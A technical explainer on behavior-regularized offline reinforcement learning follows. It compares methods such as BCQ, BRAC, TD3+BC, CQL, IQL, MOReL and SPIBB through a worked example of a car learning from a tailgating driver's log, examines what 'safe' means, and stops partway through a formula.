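# Behavior-regularized offline reinforcement learning as a safety mechanism

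## Learning from logged data, and three meanings of "safe"

Offline reinforcement learning trains a program to act using a fixed record of past decisions and their outcomes, without letting it try anything out during training. Older papers call it batch reinforcement learning. It appeals to people who have years of records and work where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, such as with patients, vehicles or heavy robots. Most of its methods include behavior regularization, a constraint or penalty that keeps the learned behavior close to the recorded behavior. Researchers first added it to fix a numerical problem in learning. Some also call the result "safe", a word that covers several claims, only one of which concerns physical harm.

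### A car and its log

When a computer drives a car along a country road, the car is always in some state, described by its speed, its position in the lane and the gap to the vehicle in front. The computer takes an action, such as turning the wheel and pressing a pedal, and the car moves to a new state. Each step earns a reward, a number that here could be the metres covered. A policy is the rule that picks the action in each state, either by choosing one action or by giving every action a probability. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history, the process is called a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning.

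The computer's task is to maximize the return, which is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

Now suppose that the computer may not drive during training. Instead it has a log of several hundred hours of a human driver's trips, cut into records of state, action, reward and next state. The human's way of driving is the behavior policy, and if five people drove, the behavior policy is a mixture of their five policies. The log's support is the set of state-action pairs to which the behavior policy gives non-zero probability. If the driver never crosses the centre line in front of an oncoming truck, the log has no record of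 what happens when someone does, and crossing there is an out-of-distribution action.

The simplest way to learn from such a log is behavior cloning, which trains a network to predict the driver's action from the state and ignores reward. The clone will usually drive about as well as the driver, or somewhat worse. Offline reinforcement learning tries to outperform the driver. The driver may have overtaken well on Monday and braked well on Tuesday, and a learner with good value estimates could combine the two. But to do so, it has to estimate what would have happened if the driver had acted differently, and the log has no data on many of those actions.

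### How taking the maximum collects errors

Q-learning, the classic way to estimate values, moves its estimate for a recorded state and action toward a target:

target = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ the recorded next state, and a′ runs over every action possible there. The target contains another of the learner's own estimates, which is called bootstrapping. A neural network gives an estimate for any action, including those the log never shows, and the estimates for those actions may be far too high or too low. The maximum then selects the ones that are too high. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, bootstrapping carries that optimistic error backward into the estimates for other states.

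An invented example shows how far this can go. In state A, a car is approaching a slow tractor. In the log, the driver brakes, receives a reward of 1, and reaches state B, right behind the tractor. The driver brakes again in B and the trip ends with reward 0, so the true value of braking in A is 1. The log never includes the car pulling out into oncoming traffic in B, which would end in a collision worth −10. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update closes half the gap between the estimate for braking in A and its target. Because a network shares its weights across all inputs, raising one estimate changes others. Suppose that each increase of 1 in the estimate for braking in A raises the estimate for pulling out in B by 1.5. The logged braking in B holds the estimate for that action at 0, but no logged data keeps the estimate for pulling out from rising.

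| Updates | Estimate for braking in A (truly 1) | Estimate for pulling out in B (truly −10) | Next target for braking in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.63 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 17.2 | 16.5 |
| 20 | 69.0 | 103.6 | 94.2 |
| 50 | about 9,070 | about 13,600 | about 12,200 |

The target grows faster than the estimate, and each update widens the gap by 17.5%. From the first update on, a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate in B pulls out into the traffic. With a drag of 1 instead of 1.5, the estimates would stop growing, but only at 10, which is ten times the true value of braking in A. A car that learned on the road would pull out once, receive the reward of −10, and correct its estimate, but the offline learner never gets that correction.

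The tractor example is invented, but the same mechanism occurs in actual training. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) call it self-excitation in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*. They derive roughly the condition that the table illustrates, which is that values diverge when an update changes the recorded pair's own estimate by less than γ times the amount it changes the estimate for the next state's chosen action. In a two-layer network, they found that a change at one input could move the output at a distant input by about 4.5 times as much. On simulated robot tasks, the chosen actions drifted to the edge of the permitted range as the values blew up, which for a car would mean full throttle or full steering lock. In one run, they fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 and forecast a collapse at step 605, which is when it happened. Their theory assumes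 that the chosen actions eventually settle down, which they observed but could not fully explain.

To test whether overestimated unfamiliar actions start the growth, *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) added a cloning term that held the policy near recorded actions. The divergence became much smaller but did not vanish. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar loop outside offline learning, in standard Q-learning on the Atari game *Alien*, where a reward for an action also raises the value of the same action in nearby states. In the offline setting, Kumar and Singh (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning*, show value estimates near 10 billion for policies whose actual returns were negative.

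### The experiments of 2019

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this fault extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They use the term for the error in a value estimate caused by a mismatch between the state-action pairs in the log and those the current policy would visit. They give three sources. The log may have no records near a pair, or too few records of a random transition to show its true probabilities. It may also have plenty of records, but in proportions that make the trained estimate accurate for the actions of the policy that produced the log and inaccurate for those of the new policy. For problems small enough to tabulate, they define the error exactly, as the policy's true value minus the value computed from the log. It is zero under every possible reward function only if the log's transition frequencies match the true ones everywhere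 the policy goes. Where actions have fixed outcomes, one record of each pair the policy visits is enough.

Their experiments took DDPG, then a leading learner for continuous actions, which trains one network to estimate values and a second to choose actions that score highly on the first. The main task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. DDPG agents produced the logs, and a fresh DDPG agent then learned from each log with no access to the simulator. They tried three kinds of log:

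- the full history of an agent that trained for 1 million steps with heavy random noise (scale 0.5) on its actions, which gives a varied log;
- the stream from an agent still in training, with noise of 0.1, while the offline agent learned from the same stream alongside it;
- 1 million steps from an agent that had already finished training and served as the expert.

They measured average reward over 10 episodes every 5,000 steps and repeated everything with 5 random seeds. They also compared the value estimates with the returns the policy actually obtained.

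The offline agent did much worse than the agent that made the log in all three settings, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The side-by-side setting is the most informative, since both agents had the same algorithm and data and differed only in which of them acted. The gap appeared in every trial. Expert data did not help either, because the offline agent overestimated the values of actions the expert never took and soon moved to them. Fujimoto and colleagues plot these returns without tabulating them, so the size of the gap has to be read from the curves.

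DDPG did learn well from only 5,000 steps of random actions on two toy problems, a pendulum and a two-jointed arm, because random actions cover such small environments adequately. For larger environments, Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning, which restricts the learner to actions like those in the log. The paper is therefore the historical starting point for methods that keep a policy near its data, but the failures it reports are not evidence against those methods, because the learners that failed had no such restriction.

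Later work confirmed the failure but complicated the explanation. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing algorithms, trained on Atari logs from a single policy, did worse than that policy. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the side-by-side test on 57 Atari games. After 100 million steps, the active and passive agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average, yet strong overestimation occurred in only about 12 of the games. When the passive agent learned from the active agent's targets, its overestimation relative to the active agent disappeared, but it still failed in all but the easiest games. They concluded that bootstrapping makes the failure worse, but that the root cause is a network that generalizes badly from a fixed set of data.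 The gap between the agents shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the training data came from the passive agent's own play, and closed when half did.

### What "safe" can mean

Kumar and Singh describe a "safe" strategy (the quotation marks are theirs) as one that gives unseen outcomes low values so that the learner does not pursue them. Their method, conservative Q-learning, does this during training. Safety here is a property of the value estimate, which should not exceed the return the policy will actually earn. Avoiding overestimates does not always require staying close to the logged data. Yue and colleagues stopped value estimates from diverging by using layer normalization, which rescales signals inside the network, without tightly constraining the policy.

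Another meaning of "safe" is that the new policy will earn no less reward than the one that generated the log. A hospital or a car maker might ask for this before replacing a system that works, and several methods come with guarantees of this type under stated assumptions. Ostrovski and colleagues' experiment shows that avoiding overestimation is not enough to meet this standard, since their passive agent still played poorly after its value estimates were no longer inflated.

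Then there is the everyday sense: the car does not hit anyone, or does so less than some tolerated amount. The usual formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds to the ordinary one a cost function c(s, a) and a cost limit κ. If R(τ) is the total reward over a trip τ and C(τ) the total cost, the problem is to find the policy π that will

maximize E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

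where E is the average over trips driven by π. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a policy that meets the condition feasible. Suppose that the car incurs a cost of 1 for every second it spends too close to the vehicle ahead, and the limit is 10 per trip. A policy that averages 23 such seconds has a normalized cost of 2.3: measured cost divided by the limit, with anything above 1 a breach. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a small constant above and below the line so that the ratio still works when the limit is 0. Limits of 10 and 5 are common in simulation; *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses both, depending on the simulator, and counts a policy as safe if its normalized cost, averaged over test episodes,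 is at most 1. An average can hide a good deal. Ninety-nine clean trips and one with a cost of 900 come to 9 per trip, or 0.9 of a limit of 10, and the policy passes.

Sober values and parity with the driver can both hold while the car is dangerous. Take a log from a habitual tailgater, with metres covered as the only reward. An accurate estimate will say that tailgating pays, because it does. A policy that copies the driver exactly earns exactly as much and sits just as close to the bumper ahead. The benchmark of Liu and colleagues has measurements of nearly this case. They cloned whole logs, then cloned only the trips that kept within the cost limit, and tested both clones in three families of simulated tasks:

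| Tasks | Clone of the whole log: reward | Clone of the whole log: normalized cost | Clone of safe trips only: reward | Clone of safe trips only: normalized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (robots) | 0.34 | 2.30 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (robots) | 0.57 | 3.35 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 0.49 | 2.09 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

Reward is scaled so that about 0 is the worst recorded return on a task and about 1 is the best. Cloning tries only to imitate the log and estimates no values, so it can't overestimate them, but its cost was still two to three times the limit. This is partly because Liu and colleagues built the logs from policies trained under many different cost limits, so a faithful copy was bound to include some costly driving. Filtering the log brought the average cost under the limit in both robot families, with some loss of reward. In driving, it brought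 the cost under the limit on two of the three tasks shown (0.14 and 0.21), but not on the hardest (3.25).

A policy can also stay within its cost limit and be useless. A parked car, for example, has a cost of zero. On the three driving tasks, CPQ, a method in the same benchmark that builds cost penalties into its value estimates, averaged 0.05 of the cost limit but earned a reward of −0.06, less than the worst trip in the logged data.

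Some papers directly connect staying close to the log with avoiding hazards. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) claims that offline learning is safe without any special cost term if the log contains only safe states. The tailgater's log doesn't meet this condition, because nearly every trip in it includes unsafe states.

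## How the methods keep a policy near the log

*Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways that offline methods can keep a policy near the log. Policy regularization keeps the learned policy close to the behavior policy, while value regularization lowers the value estimates of actions that have little support in the log.

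The tailgating driver is behind the tractor again, just before a blind bend. The log holds 1,000 visits to this state. The driver stayed close to the tractor on 790 of them, dropped back on 200, and pulled out to overtake on 10. The road happened to be clear all ten times, so the estimated value of pulling out is high, and the log doesn't include the collision that overtaking there would eventually cause.

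| Action | Share of the log | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping back (careful) | 20% | 4 |
| Tailgating (risky habit) | 79% | 5 |
| Pulling out (disastrous) | 1% | 9 |

Ordinary Q-learning takes the highest estimate and pulls out every time. A perfect clone pulls out on 1% of visits, as the driver did.

### Choosing among actions like the logged ones

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed as the cure for extrapolation error, takes three steps at each state:

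1. A generative model of the log proposes n candidate actions for this state. Fujimoto and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to turn random noise into samples resembling its training data.
2. A second network shifts each candidate by at most Φ, toward higher estimated value.
3. The critic, which is the value network, scores the shifted candidates, and the policy takes the best one.

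In symbols, with G for the generative model and ξ for the shift:

π(s) = the action aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ) with the highest Q, where a₁, …, aₙ come from G(s) and |ξ| ≤ Φ

The learning target takes its maximum over the same candidates instead of over all actions, so it can only pick up errors close to logged behavior. BCQ also trains two critics and builds the target from 75% of the lower estimate and 25% of the higher one. Estimates of 4.9 and 5.1 for a next state give a value of 4.95, while estimates of 2 and 9 give 3.75, well below their average of 5.5. The two estimates tend to differ most where data are thin, so this weighting steers the policy toward familiar states as well as familiar actions.

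BCQ is behavior cloning with one candidate (n = 1) and no shift (Φ = 0), and ordinary Q-learning with unlimited candidates and shifts. At the bend, pulling out is rare in the log. If the generative model reproduced the driver's shares exactly, ten candidates would include pulling out on 9.6% of visits, and a hundred would include it on 63%. The critic's estimate for pulling out is the highest, at 9, so BCQ chooses it whenever it is a candidate. With ten candidates, the car would therefore pull out almost ten times as often as the driver.

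For problems small enough to tabulate, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best policy that stays inside the log, and that from any logged state this policy earns at least as much reward as the behavior policy. The proof has three conditions: the learner uses only state-action pairs that occur in the log, each action has a fixed outcome, and every next state in the log also appears there as a starting point (unless the trip ends in it). The bend violates the second condition, since the outcome of pulling out depends on whether a car is coming. Ten lucky records are enough to make the action admissible and give it a false value. The guarantee also applies only to reward, which here is distance covered.

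When there are only a few discrete actions, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* replaces the sampling and shifting with a simpler rule based on a threshold τ. A cloned policy estimates each action's probability, and the learner keeps only the actions whose probability, divided by that of the most common action, exceeds τ. Setting τ = 0 gives Q-learning, and τ = 1 gives imitation. At the bend, this ratio is 1 for tailgating, 0.20/0.79 ≈ 0.25 for dropping back, and 0.01/0.79 ≈ 0.013 for pulling out. The Atari experiments used τ = 0.3, which at the bend would remove both the disastrous action (pulling out) and the careful one (dropping back), leaving only tailgating. With τ = 0.2, dropping back stays available, but the critic still gives tailgating the higher value, 5 against 4.

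On nine Atari games, the threshold version beat every other method tested. On most of them, though, it only matched the partly trained agent that generated the log, run without its exploratory noise, and the paper describes the result as closer to robust imitation.

### Charging the policy for departing from the log

A second design leaves every action available and puts a price on departure. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out a general form of it, which they call BRAC (behavior regularized actor critic). The actor is the policy network, which in DDPG maximizes the critic's score alone. In BRAC it maximizes

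average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions − α · D(π(·|s), β(·|s))

where β is the behavior policy, D is some measure of the difference between two distributions over actions, and α sets the price. This version is policy regularization in the narrow sense. In the value-penalty version, the critic's target carries the charge as well:

target = r + γ · [Q(s′, a′) − α · D(π(·|s′), β(·|s′))]

When the critic's value estimates include the penalty for departing from the log, an action loses value if it leads to states where the policy will have to leave the log. If only the actor's objective includes the penalty, it covers only the departure in the current state.

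The most common choice for D is the KL divergence, the average over the policy's own actions of ln(π/β). With this choice the best policy for a given critic has an exact form, which Dong and colleagues use as their starting point:

π(a|s) = β(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/α) / W(s)

W(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The policy is the behavior policy, reweighted so that actions with high estimates become more frequent and actions with low estimates less frequent. At the bend, the choice of α gives very different drivers:

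| Price α | Dropping back | Tailgating | Pulling out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 5.2% | 56.0% | 38.7% |
| 3 | 14.8% | 81.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 18.4% | 80.1% | 1.5% |
| The log | 20% | 79% | 1% |

All of these policies pull out more often than the driver did, and none drops back more often. A high penalty for departing from the log shrinks this harmful increase in pulling out but can't turn it into a decrease, because the formula always multiplies the probability of the action with the highest estimate by more than 1.

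The right price depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward were ten times larger, α would have to be ten times larger to give the same policy. TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu introduced in 2021 as a deliberately minimal method, removes this dependence. It takes TD3, a successor to the DDPG learner of the earlier experiments, and adds one cloning term, so that the policy, which gives a single action π(s) for each state, maximizes the average over the log of

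λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

Here a is the logged action, and λ is a constant (2.5 by default) divided by the average size of the critic's estimates, so scaling all rewards by ten doesn't change the balance between the critic's estimate and the penalty. The penalty is the squared distance between the chosen action and the logged one, so the method needs no separate model of the behavior policy.

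Wu and colleagues tested which of these choices matter. For each of four simulated robots, they partly trained a policy, added different kinds of noise to it, and collected five logs of 1 million steps. All four versions of D they tried produced policies much better than the partly trained one, and none was consistently ahead. The value penalty did slightly better than the narrow version in most cases but was slightly more sensitive to its settings.

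Two of their findings matter more for safety than the ranking does. First, the critic's own estimates were a poor guide to which policy would perform well. For each variant and robot, they chose the best combination of six learning rates and five regularization strengths by running the resulting policies in the simulator, which someone who has only a log can't do. Second, BEAR, an earlier method that sets a ceiling on the departure and raises α whenever the policy exceeds it, didn't work as a hard limit. With the recommended ceiling, α kept rising throughout training, which implies that the policy almost never met the constraint and that the ceiling acted as a large penalty.

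*BRAC+* (2021) proves that, under mild assumptions, value estimates can diverge even when the policy update includes behavior regularization, and it adds a penalty on the critic's gradient to prevent this. Estimates can also diverge downward. In the benchmark paper's Atari experiments, KL-control, which includes a KL penalty in its value estimates, often did well at first and then failed as those estimates fell without limit.

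### Lowering the values of rare actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) has no explicit constraint on the policy. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change the critic's training instead, so that a policy that simply follows the critic will tend to stay near the log. Besides fitting its usual target, the critic minimizes

α · (average Q over actions drawn from μ − average Q over logged actions)

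The distribution μ covers the actions whose value estimates the designer wants to lower. The first term lowers those estimates, and the second raises the estimates of logged actions.

The effect is easy to derive when each state and action has its own table entry. In a given state, the part of the loss that involves the entry Q(a) is

α · (μ(a) − β(a)) · Q(a) + ½ · β(a) · (Q(a) − target)²

The squared error carries the weight β(a) because the log shows the action that often. Setting the derivative to zero gives α(μ − β) + β(Q − target) = 0, and dividing by β gives

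Q(a) = target − α · (μ(a)/β(a) − 1)

So the estimate falls if μ gives the action more weight than the log does and rises if it gives less. At the bend, take α = 1 and let μ be uniform, with a third for each action:

| Action | μ/β | Change in estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping back | 0.333/0.20 = 1.67 | −0.67 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Tailgating | 0.333/0.79 = 0.42 | +0.58 | 5 | 5.58 |
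| Pulling out | 0.333/0.01 = 33.3 | −32.3 | 9 | −23.3 |

The car no longer pulls out, because even a small α, anything above about 0.12, puts pulling out below tailgating. But the formula uses only how often the driver took each action, so it favors tailgating for being frequent. Tailgating's lead over dropping back has grown from 1 to 2.25. The car would now drop back only if the original estimate for doing so were above 6.24, even though tailgating was worth only 5.

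The average estimate over the driver's own mix of actions is 4.84 both before and after, because the changes always cancel when weighted by β. Kumar and colleagues point out that individual estimates can therefore end up too high, as the one for tailgating now is. Their guarantee is that if μ is the learned policy and α is large enough to cover sampling error, the policy's average estimated value in every logged state is at most its true value. A simpler version without the second term lowers every estimate below its true value. In the table, it would subtract 1 more from each entry and leave the ranking unchanged.

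The derivation also requires β(a) to be above zero, which Kumar and colleagues assume for simplicity. For an action the log never shows, the squared-error term disappears and only α · μ(a) · Q(a) remains, so a table entry would fall forever. A network's shared weights keep this from happening literally, but they also spread the penalty. Dong and colleagues warn that it can affect nearby actions that the log supports, and that it does not distinguish an unreliable action from a good one that was rarely tried. Dropping back is a mild case of the second problem.

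In practice, the standard version replaces the fixed, uniform μ with one that weights each action in proportion to exp(Q), so the penalty falls most heavily on the actions with the highest current estimates. At the bend, this puts 97.6% of μ on pulling out. After one update, the estimates are 4.97 for dropping back, 5.98 for tailgating and −87.6 for pulling out. Dropping back does better than it did under the uniform μ, but tailgating still leads it by 1.01, nearly the original margin.

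Although CQL constrains values, Kumar and colleagues show that it amounts to a penalty on the policy. When μ is the policy itself, the method maximizes the return in the logged data minus α/(1 − γ) times the average, over the states the policy visits, of

Σ π(a|s) · (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1)

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this quantity as the Pearson χ² divergence, which is zero only if the two policies match. It penalizes rare actions much more than KL does. A car that always pulls out at the bend has a KL divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 from the driver and a χ² divergence of 99. If the penalty weight is 1 and the bend is the only decision, the best policy under the χ² penalty pulls out on 3.1% of visits, against 38.7% under KL. That is still three times the driver's rate, because the penalty is small for a policy that seldom pulls out. The uniform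 μ in the table is stricter, since it lowers the action's estimated value however often the policy takes it.

Kumar and colleagues use the same objective to derive a guarantee of the second kind of safety, parity with the existing policy. With high probability, the learned policy earns at least as much as the behavior policy, minus a margin that shrinks as the log records more visits to each state and grows with the χ² divergence between the two policies.

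They also measured how the two designs affected the critic. On logs from the simulated hopper, they compared the critic's values for logged actions with its highest value among randomly drawn ones. The random actions generally scored lower under CQL. Under BEAR, which constrains only the policy, they scored higher, and on expert data the gap widened through training until the policy's performance collapsed. A constraint on the policy can leave the false estimate of 9 in place and only keep the car from acting on it, while CQL removes the estimate.

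### Learning only from logged actions

Implicit Q-learning, from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), avoids the problem at its source by never evaluating an action outside the log. The method still needs something like the maximum over actions, or it would only estimate the value of the driver's own policy. It gets this from a second network V(s), which it fits to the estimates of logged actions with a lopsided squared error. With u = Q(s, a) − V(s), the loss is

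w · u² if u is positive, and (1 − w) · u² if u is negative

The V(s) that minimizes this loss is called an expectile. At w = 0.5 it is the ordinary mean. As w approaches 1, the loss penalizes underestimates more heavily, and V(s) rises toward the best value among the logged actions. At the bend, V is 4.84 for w = 0.5, 4.95 for w = 0.7, 5.15 for w = 0.9 and 6.90 for w = 0.99. The critic then learns from the target r + γ · V(s′), which takes no maximum and uses only actions the driver took.

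Implicit Q-learning trains the policy last, by cloning the log with each record weighted by exp((Q − V)/α), so better-than-usual actions count for more. V is the same for all actions in a state, so it drops out and leaves β · exp(Q/α), the same formula as under the KL penalty. Implicit Q-learning therefore aims at the same policies as the earlier table, and at α = 1 it too would pull out on 38.7% of visits. If the driver had never pulled out, the formula would give that action zero probability at any α. Rare actions do appear in the log, so the method can still favor them if they had lucky outcomes.

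### Counting records and modelling the road

Two further designs come mostly from theory and from planning. Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), which Jin, Yang and Wang analysed in 2021, works backward from the last step of a task and subtracts from each estimate a penalty large enough to cover its likely error. In a table, the penalty is c/√N, where N is the number of records. With c = 20, the 200, 790 and 10 records at the bend give penalties of 1.41, 0.71 and 6.32, and the estimates become 2.59, 4.29 and 2.68. Tailgating again has the highest estimate, but for a different reason than under CQL.

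The difference between PEVI and CQL appears as the log grows. With a hundred times as many visits in the same proportions, PEVI's penalties fall to a tenth of their size, and the penalty for pulling out is only 0.63. But the log would then hold 1,000 overtakes instead of ten, and the collisions among them would have corrected the estimate of 9. CQL's penalty depends only on the proportions, so with α and μ fixed it would still subtract 32.3. Kumar and colleagues note that the α their guarantee requires falls as data accumulate, but whoever trains the policy has to lower it.

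MOReL, from Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2020), applies pessimism to a model of the world. It uses the log to train several networks that predict the next state, and it treats a state-action pair as unknown if their predictions differ by more than a threshold. In the learned model, every unknown pair leads to a halt state with a large negative reward. A planner then searches this model for the best policy. The policy can depart from the driver's habits wherever the predictions agree, so an action is not penalized just for being rare. This could help the policy learn to drop back at the bend, since MOReL does not lower that action's estimated value as CQL-style methods do. It could also allow pulling out, since the networks all learned from the same ten clear roads and may well agree that the road is clear. Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2026) point out another drawback in *RAMAC*,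 that small prediction errors compound over long plans.

### What "close" measures

At the bend, the three actions are discrete, so closeness to the log depends on how often the policy chooses each action compared with how often that action appears in the log. Steering angles are continuous, so a policy can be close to the log by one measure and far from it by another.

Suppose a fallen branch lies in the middle of the road. In half of the records the driver swerved left, at −1 on some steering scale, and in the other half the driver swerved right, at +1. Both are safe. The average of the two is 0, which is straight into the branch. Take three policies: one drives straight on, one always swerves right, and one swerves left or right with equal probability, as the driver did. The usual measures of departure disagree about them:

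| Measure of departure | Straight on | Always right | Left or right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared distance to a logged action | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared maximum mean discrepancy | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the log | infinite | 0.69 | 0 |
| Inside the support? | no | yes | yes |

Under the squared distance, which is the TD3+BC penalty, the crash is the closest of the three. A TD3+BC policy would settle there without a strong signal from the critic, whose training data include no case of anyone hitting the branch. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability would have to move along the steering scale to turn one policy into the other, and it is the same for the crash and a clean swerve. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the measure in BEAR, is computed from the average similarity between pairs of actions, within each policy and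 across the two. With e^(−distance) as the similarity, the swerve is closer than the crash.

The KL divergence compares densities, meaning how often the log shows each action. With the true behavior policy, it correctly gives the crash an infinite penalty, but the learner has only an estimate of that policy. If the estimate is a single bell curve, the best fit to these records has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its density is 0.40 at the branch and 0.24 at either swerve, so the penalty treats the crash as the driver's most typical action. Dong and colleagues describe this failure for simple policy networks in general, where the separate modes collapse into one and the method can classify a good logged action as unfamiliar.

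Support is the simplest criterion, since an action is either in it or not. Kumar and colleagues, who designed BEAR, argued that a method should match only the support and let the policy concentrate on the best logged actions. "Always right" is such a policy, and its KL penalty is 0.69 because it ignores half the records. Wu and colleagues tried two measures built for support matching and saw no clear benefit. They suspected that noise in their logs varied the states more than the actions within any one state. Their logs came from one partly trained policy plus noise, so they probably contained few situations like the branch, and the result is weak evidence about logs from several drivers with different habits.

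BCQ's bounded shift is a distance limit around proposals that should already lie in the support. Fukazawa and colleagues give the condition under which the limit keeps actions there. For a proposed action b, it is

distance from b to the nearest action outside the support > Φ

If a proposal lies more than Φ from the edge of the support, no shift of size Φ or less can leave the support. Otherwise, the constraint doesn't prevent it. Suppose the right swerves in the log are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2, and Φ is 0.05, the value Fujimoto and colleagues used. A proposal of 1.0 is 0.2 from either edge, so it is safe. A proposal of 0.82 is only 0.02 from the edge, and a shift could take it to 0.77, where the car might clip the branch. A quarter of all proposals lie within 0.05 of an edge. If the driver always swerved within a band 0.1 wide or narrower, no proposal would meet the condition.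 Fukazawa and colleagues also prove that, as long as the policy keeps some minimum density on a region just outside the support, further training of the shift cannot reduce the probability of leaving to zero.

Their alternative applies the cloning term directly to the final policy, a diffusion model that can represent several separate modes. They show that in any state, the probability of an action outside the support is at most 1 − exp(−D), where D is the KL divergence of the policy from the behavior policy. This KL runs in the opposite direction from BRAC's. It averages over the logged actions, so it penalizes a policy for giving low probability to actions the driver took. The bound is 1% at D = 0.01, 9.5% at 0.1, and 50% at 0.69. The "always right" policy never leaves the support, but its D is infinite, so the bound is 100% and rules nothing out.

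A second bound limits how much the average outcome in the worst 10% of cases can differ between the two policies. It grows with the square root of D. At D = 0.02 it already equals the whole range of possible outcomes, so it guarantees nothing about rare accidents unless D is even smaller. The diffusion model's training loss is only a stand-in for D, so both bounds describe an idealized version of the method.

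To check the mechanism, Fukazawa and colleagues measured how often trained policies chose actions more than three times the median distance from the nearest logged action in a similar state.

| Simulated robot | Cloning term on the final policy | Bounded shift, simple generative model | Bounded shift, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.4% |
| Walker2d | 1.0% | 5.6% | 18.5% |
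| Hopper | 1.2% | 11.6% | 22.7% |

The rates for bounded shifts vary a lot between the three training runs (the 35.4% rate has a standard deviation of 25.9), but the ranking is the same on every robot. A better generative model did not help. The bounded-shift methods here are risk-averse and related to BCQ, so the percentages do not apply to BCQ itself.

Fukazawa and colleagues also built a toy problem in which the log covers two areas: a safe centre with moderate reward, and a surrounding ring with higher average reward but rare, very large penalties. The bounded-shift policies put many of their actions in the empty gap between the two. Another policy used a flow model, a generative model that can also represent separate modes, and combined a cloning term with ordinary value maximization. It mostly kept to the logged areas but still chose actions on the ring.

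## The view that staying near the data makes a policy safe

The people whose actions are logged usually avoid disasters. Professional drivers don't steer into oncoming traffic, and a driving instructor takes the wheel before a pupil can. If a log comes from such people, it lacks the worst actions, and a policy that takes only logged actions will never take them. On this view, the constraint that researchers added to control value estimates also keeps the policy away from harm, without anyone having to list the harms in advance.

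Recent theory describes the constraint in similar terms. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts optimism, which pushes a learner outside the current data distribution to explore, with pessimism, which keeps it inside. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats offline learning as a case of proxy hacking, in which the learner exploits errors in its value estimates. It describes conservative Q-learning and MOReL as heuristics against this exploitation.

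### Copying the old policy where records are few

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, start from an organisation that already runs a policy, the baseline, and wants a better one. They have in mind cases where a bad update does damage for a long time, such as software on many devices that nobody can patch quickly, or crop and clinical decisions whose results take years to appear. Their method, SPIBB, builds a model of the environment from the frequencies in the log and then works as follows:

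1. Mark every state-action pair with fewer than N∧ records as uncertain.
2. Give each uncertain action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.
3. In each state, give all the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action has the highest estimated value.
4. Recompute the values of the new policy and repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

At the blind bend, where the log has 200 records of dropping back, 790 of tailgating and 10 of pulling out, the result depends on the threshold:

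| Threshold N∧ | Dropping back | Tailgating | Pulling out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or lower | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 11 to 200 | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| 201 or higher | 20% | 79% | 1% |

SPIBB does not use the estimate of 9 until the number of overtakes in the log reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 11 or more, the car pulls out exactly as often as the driver did, whereas under a KL penalty it pulled out more often at every penalty weight. With a threshold of 10, which Laroche and colleagues used in some of their experiments, ten lucky overtakes are enough for SPIBB to use the estimate.

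Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy earns at least the baseline's expected return minus a margin ζ:

ζ = (4 · V / (1 − γ)) · √((2 / N∧) · ln(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ)) − G

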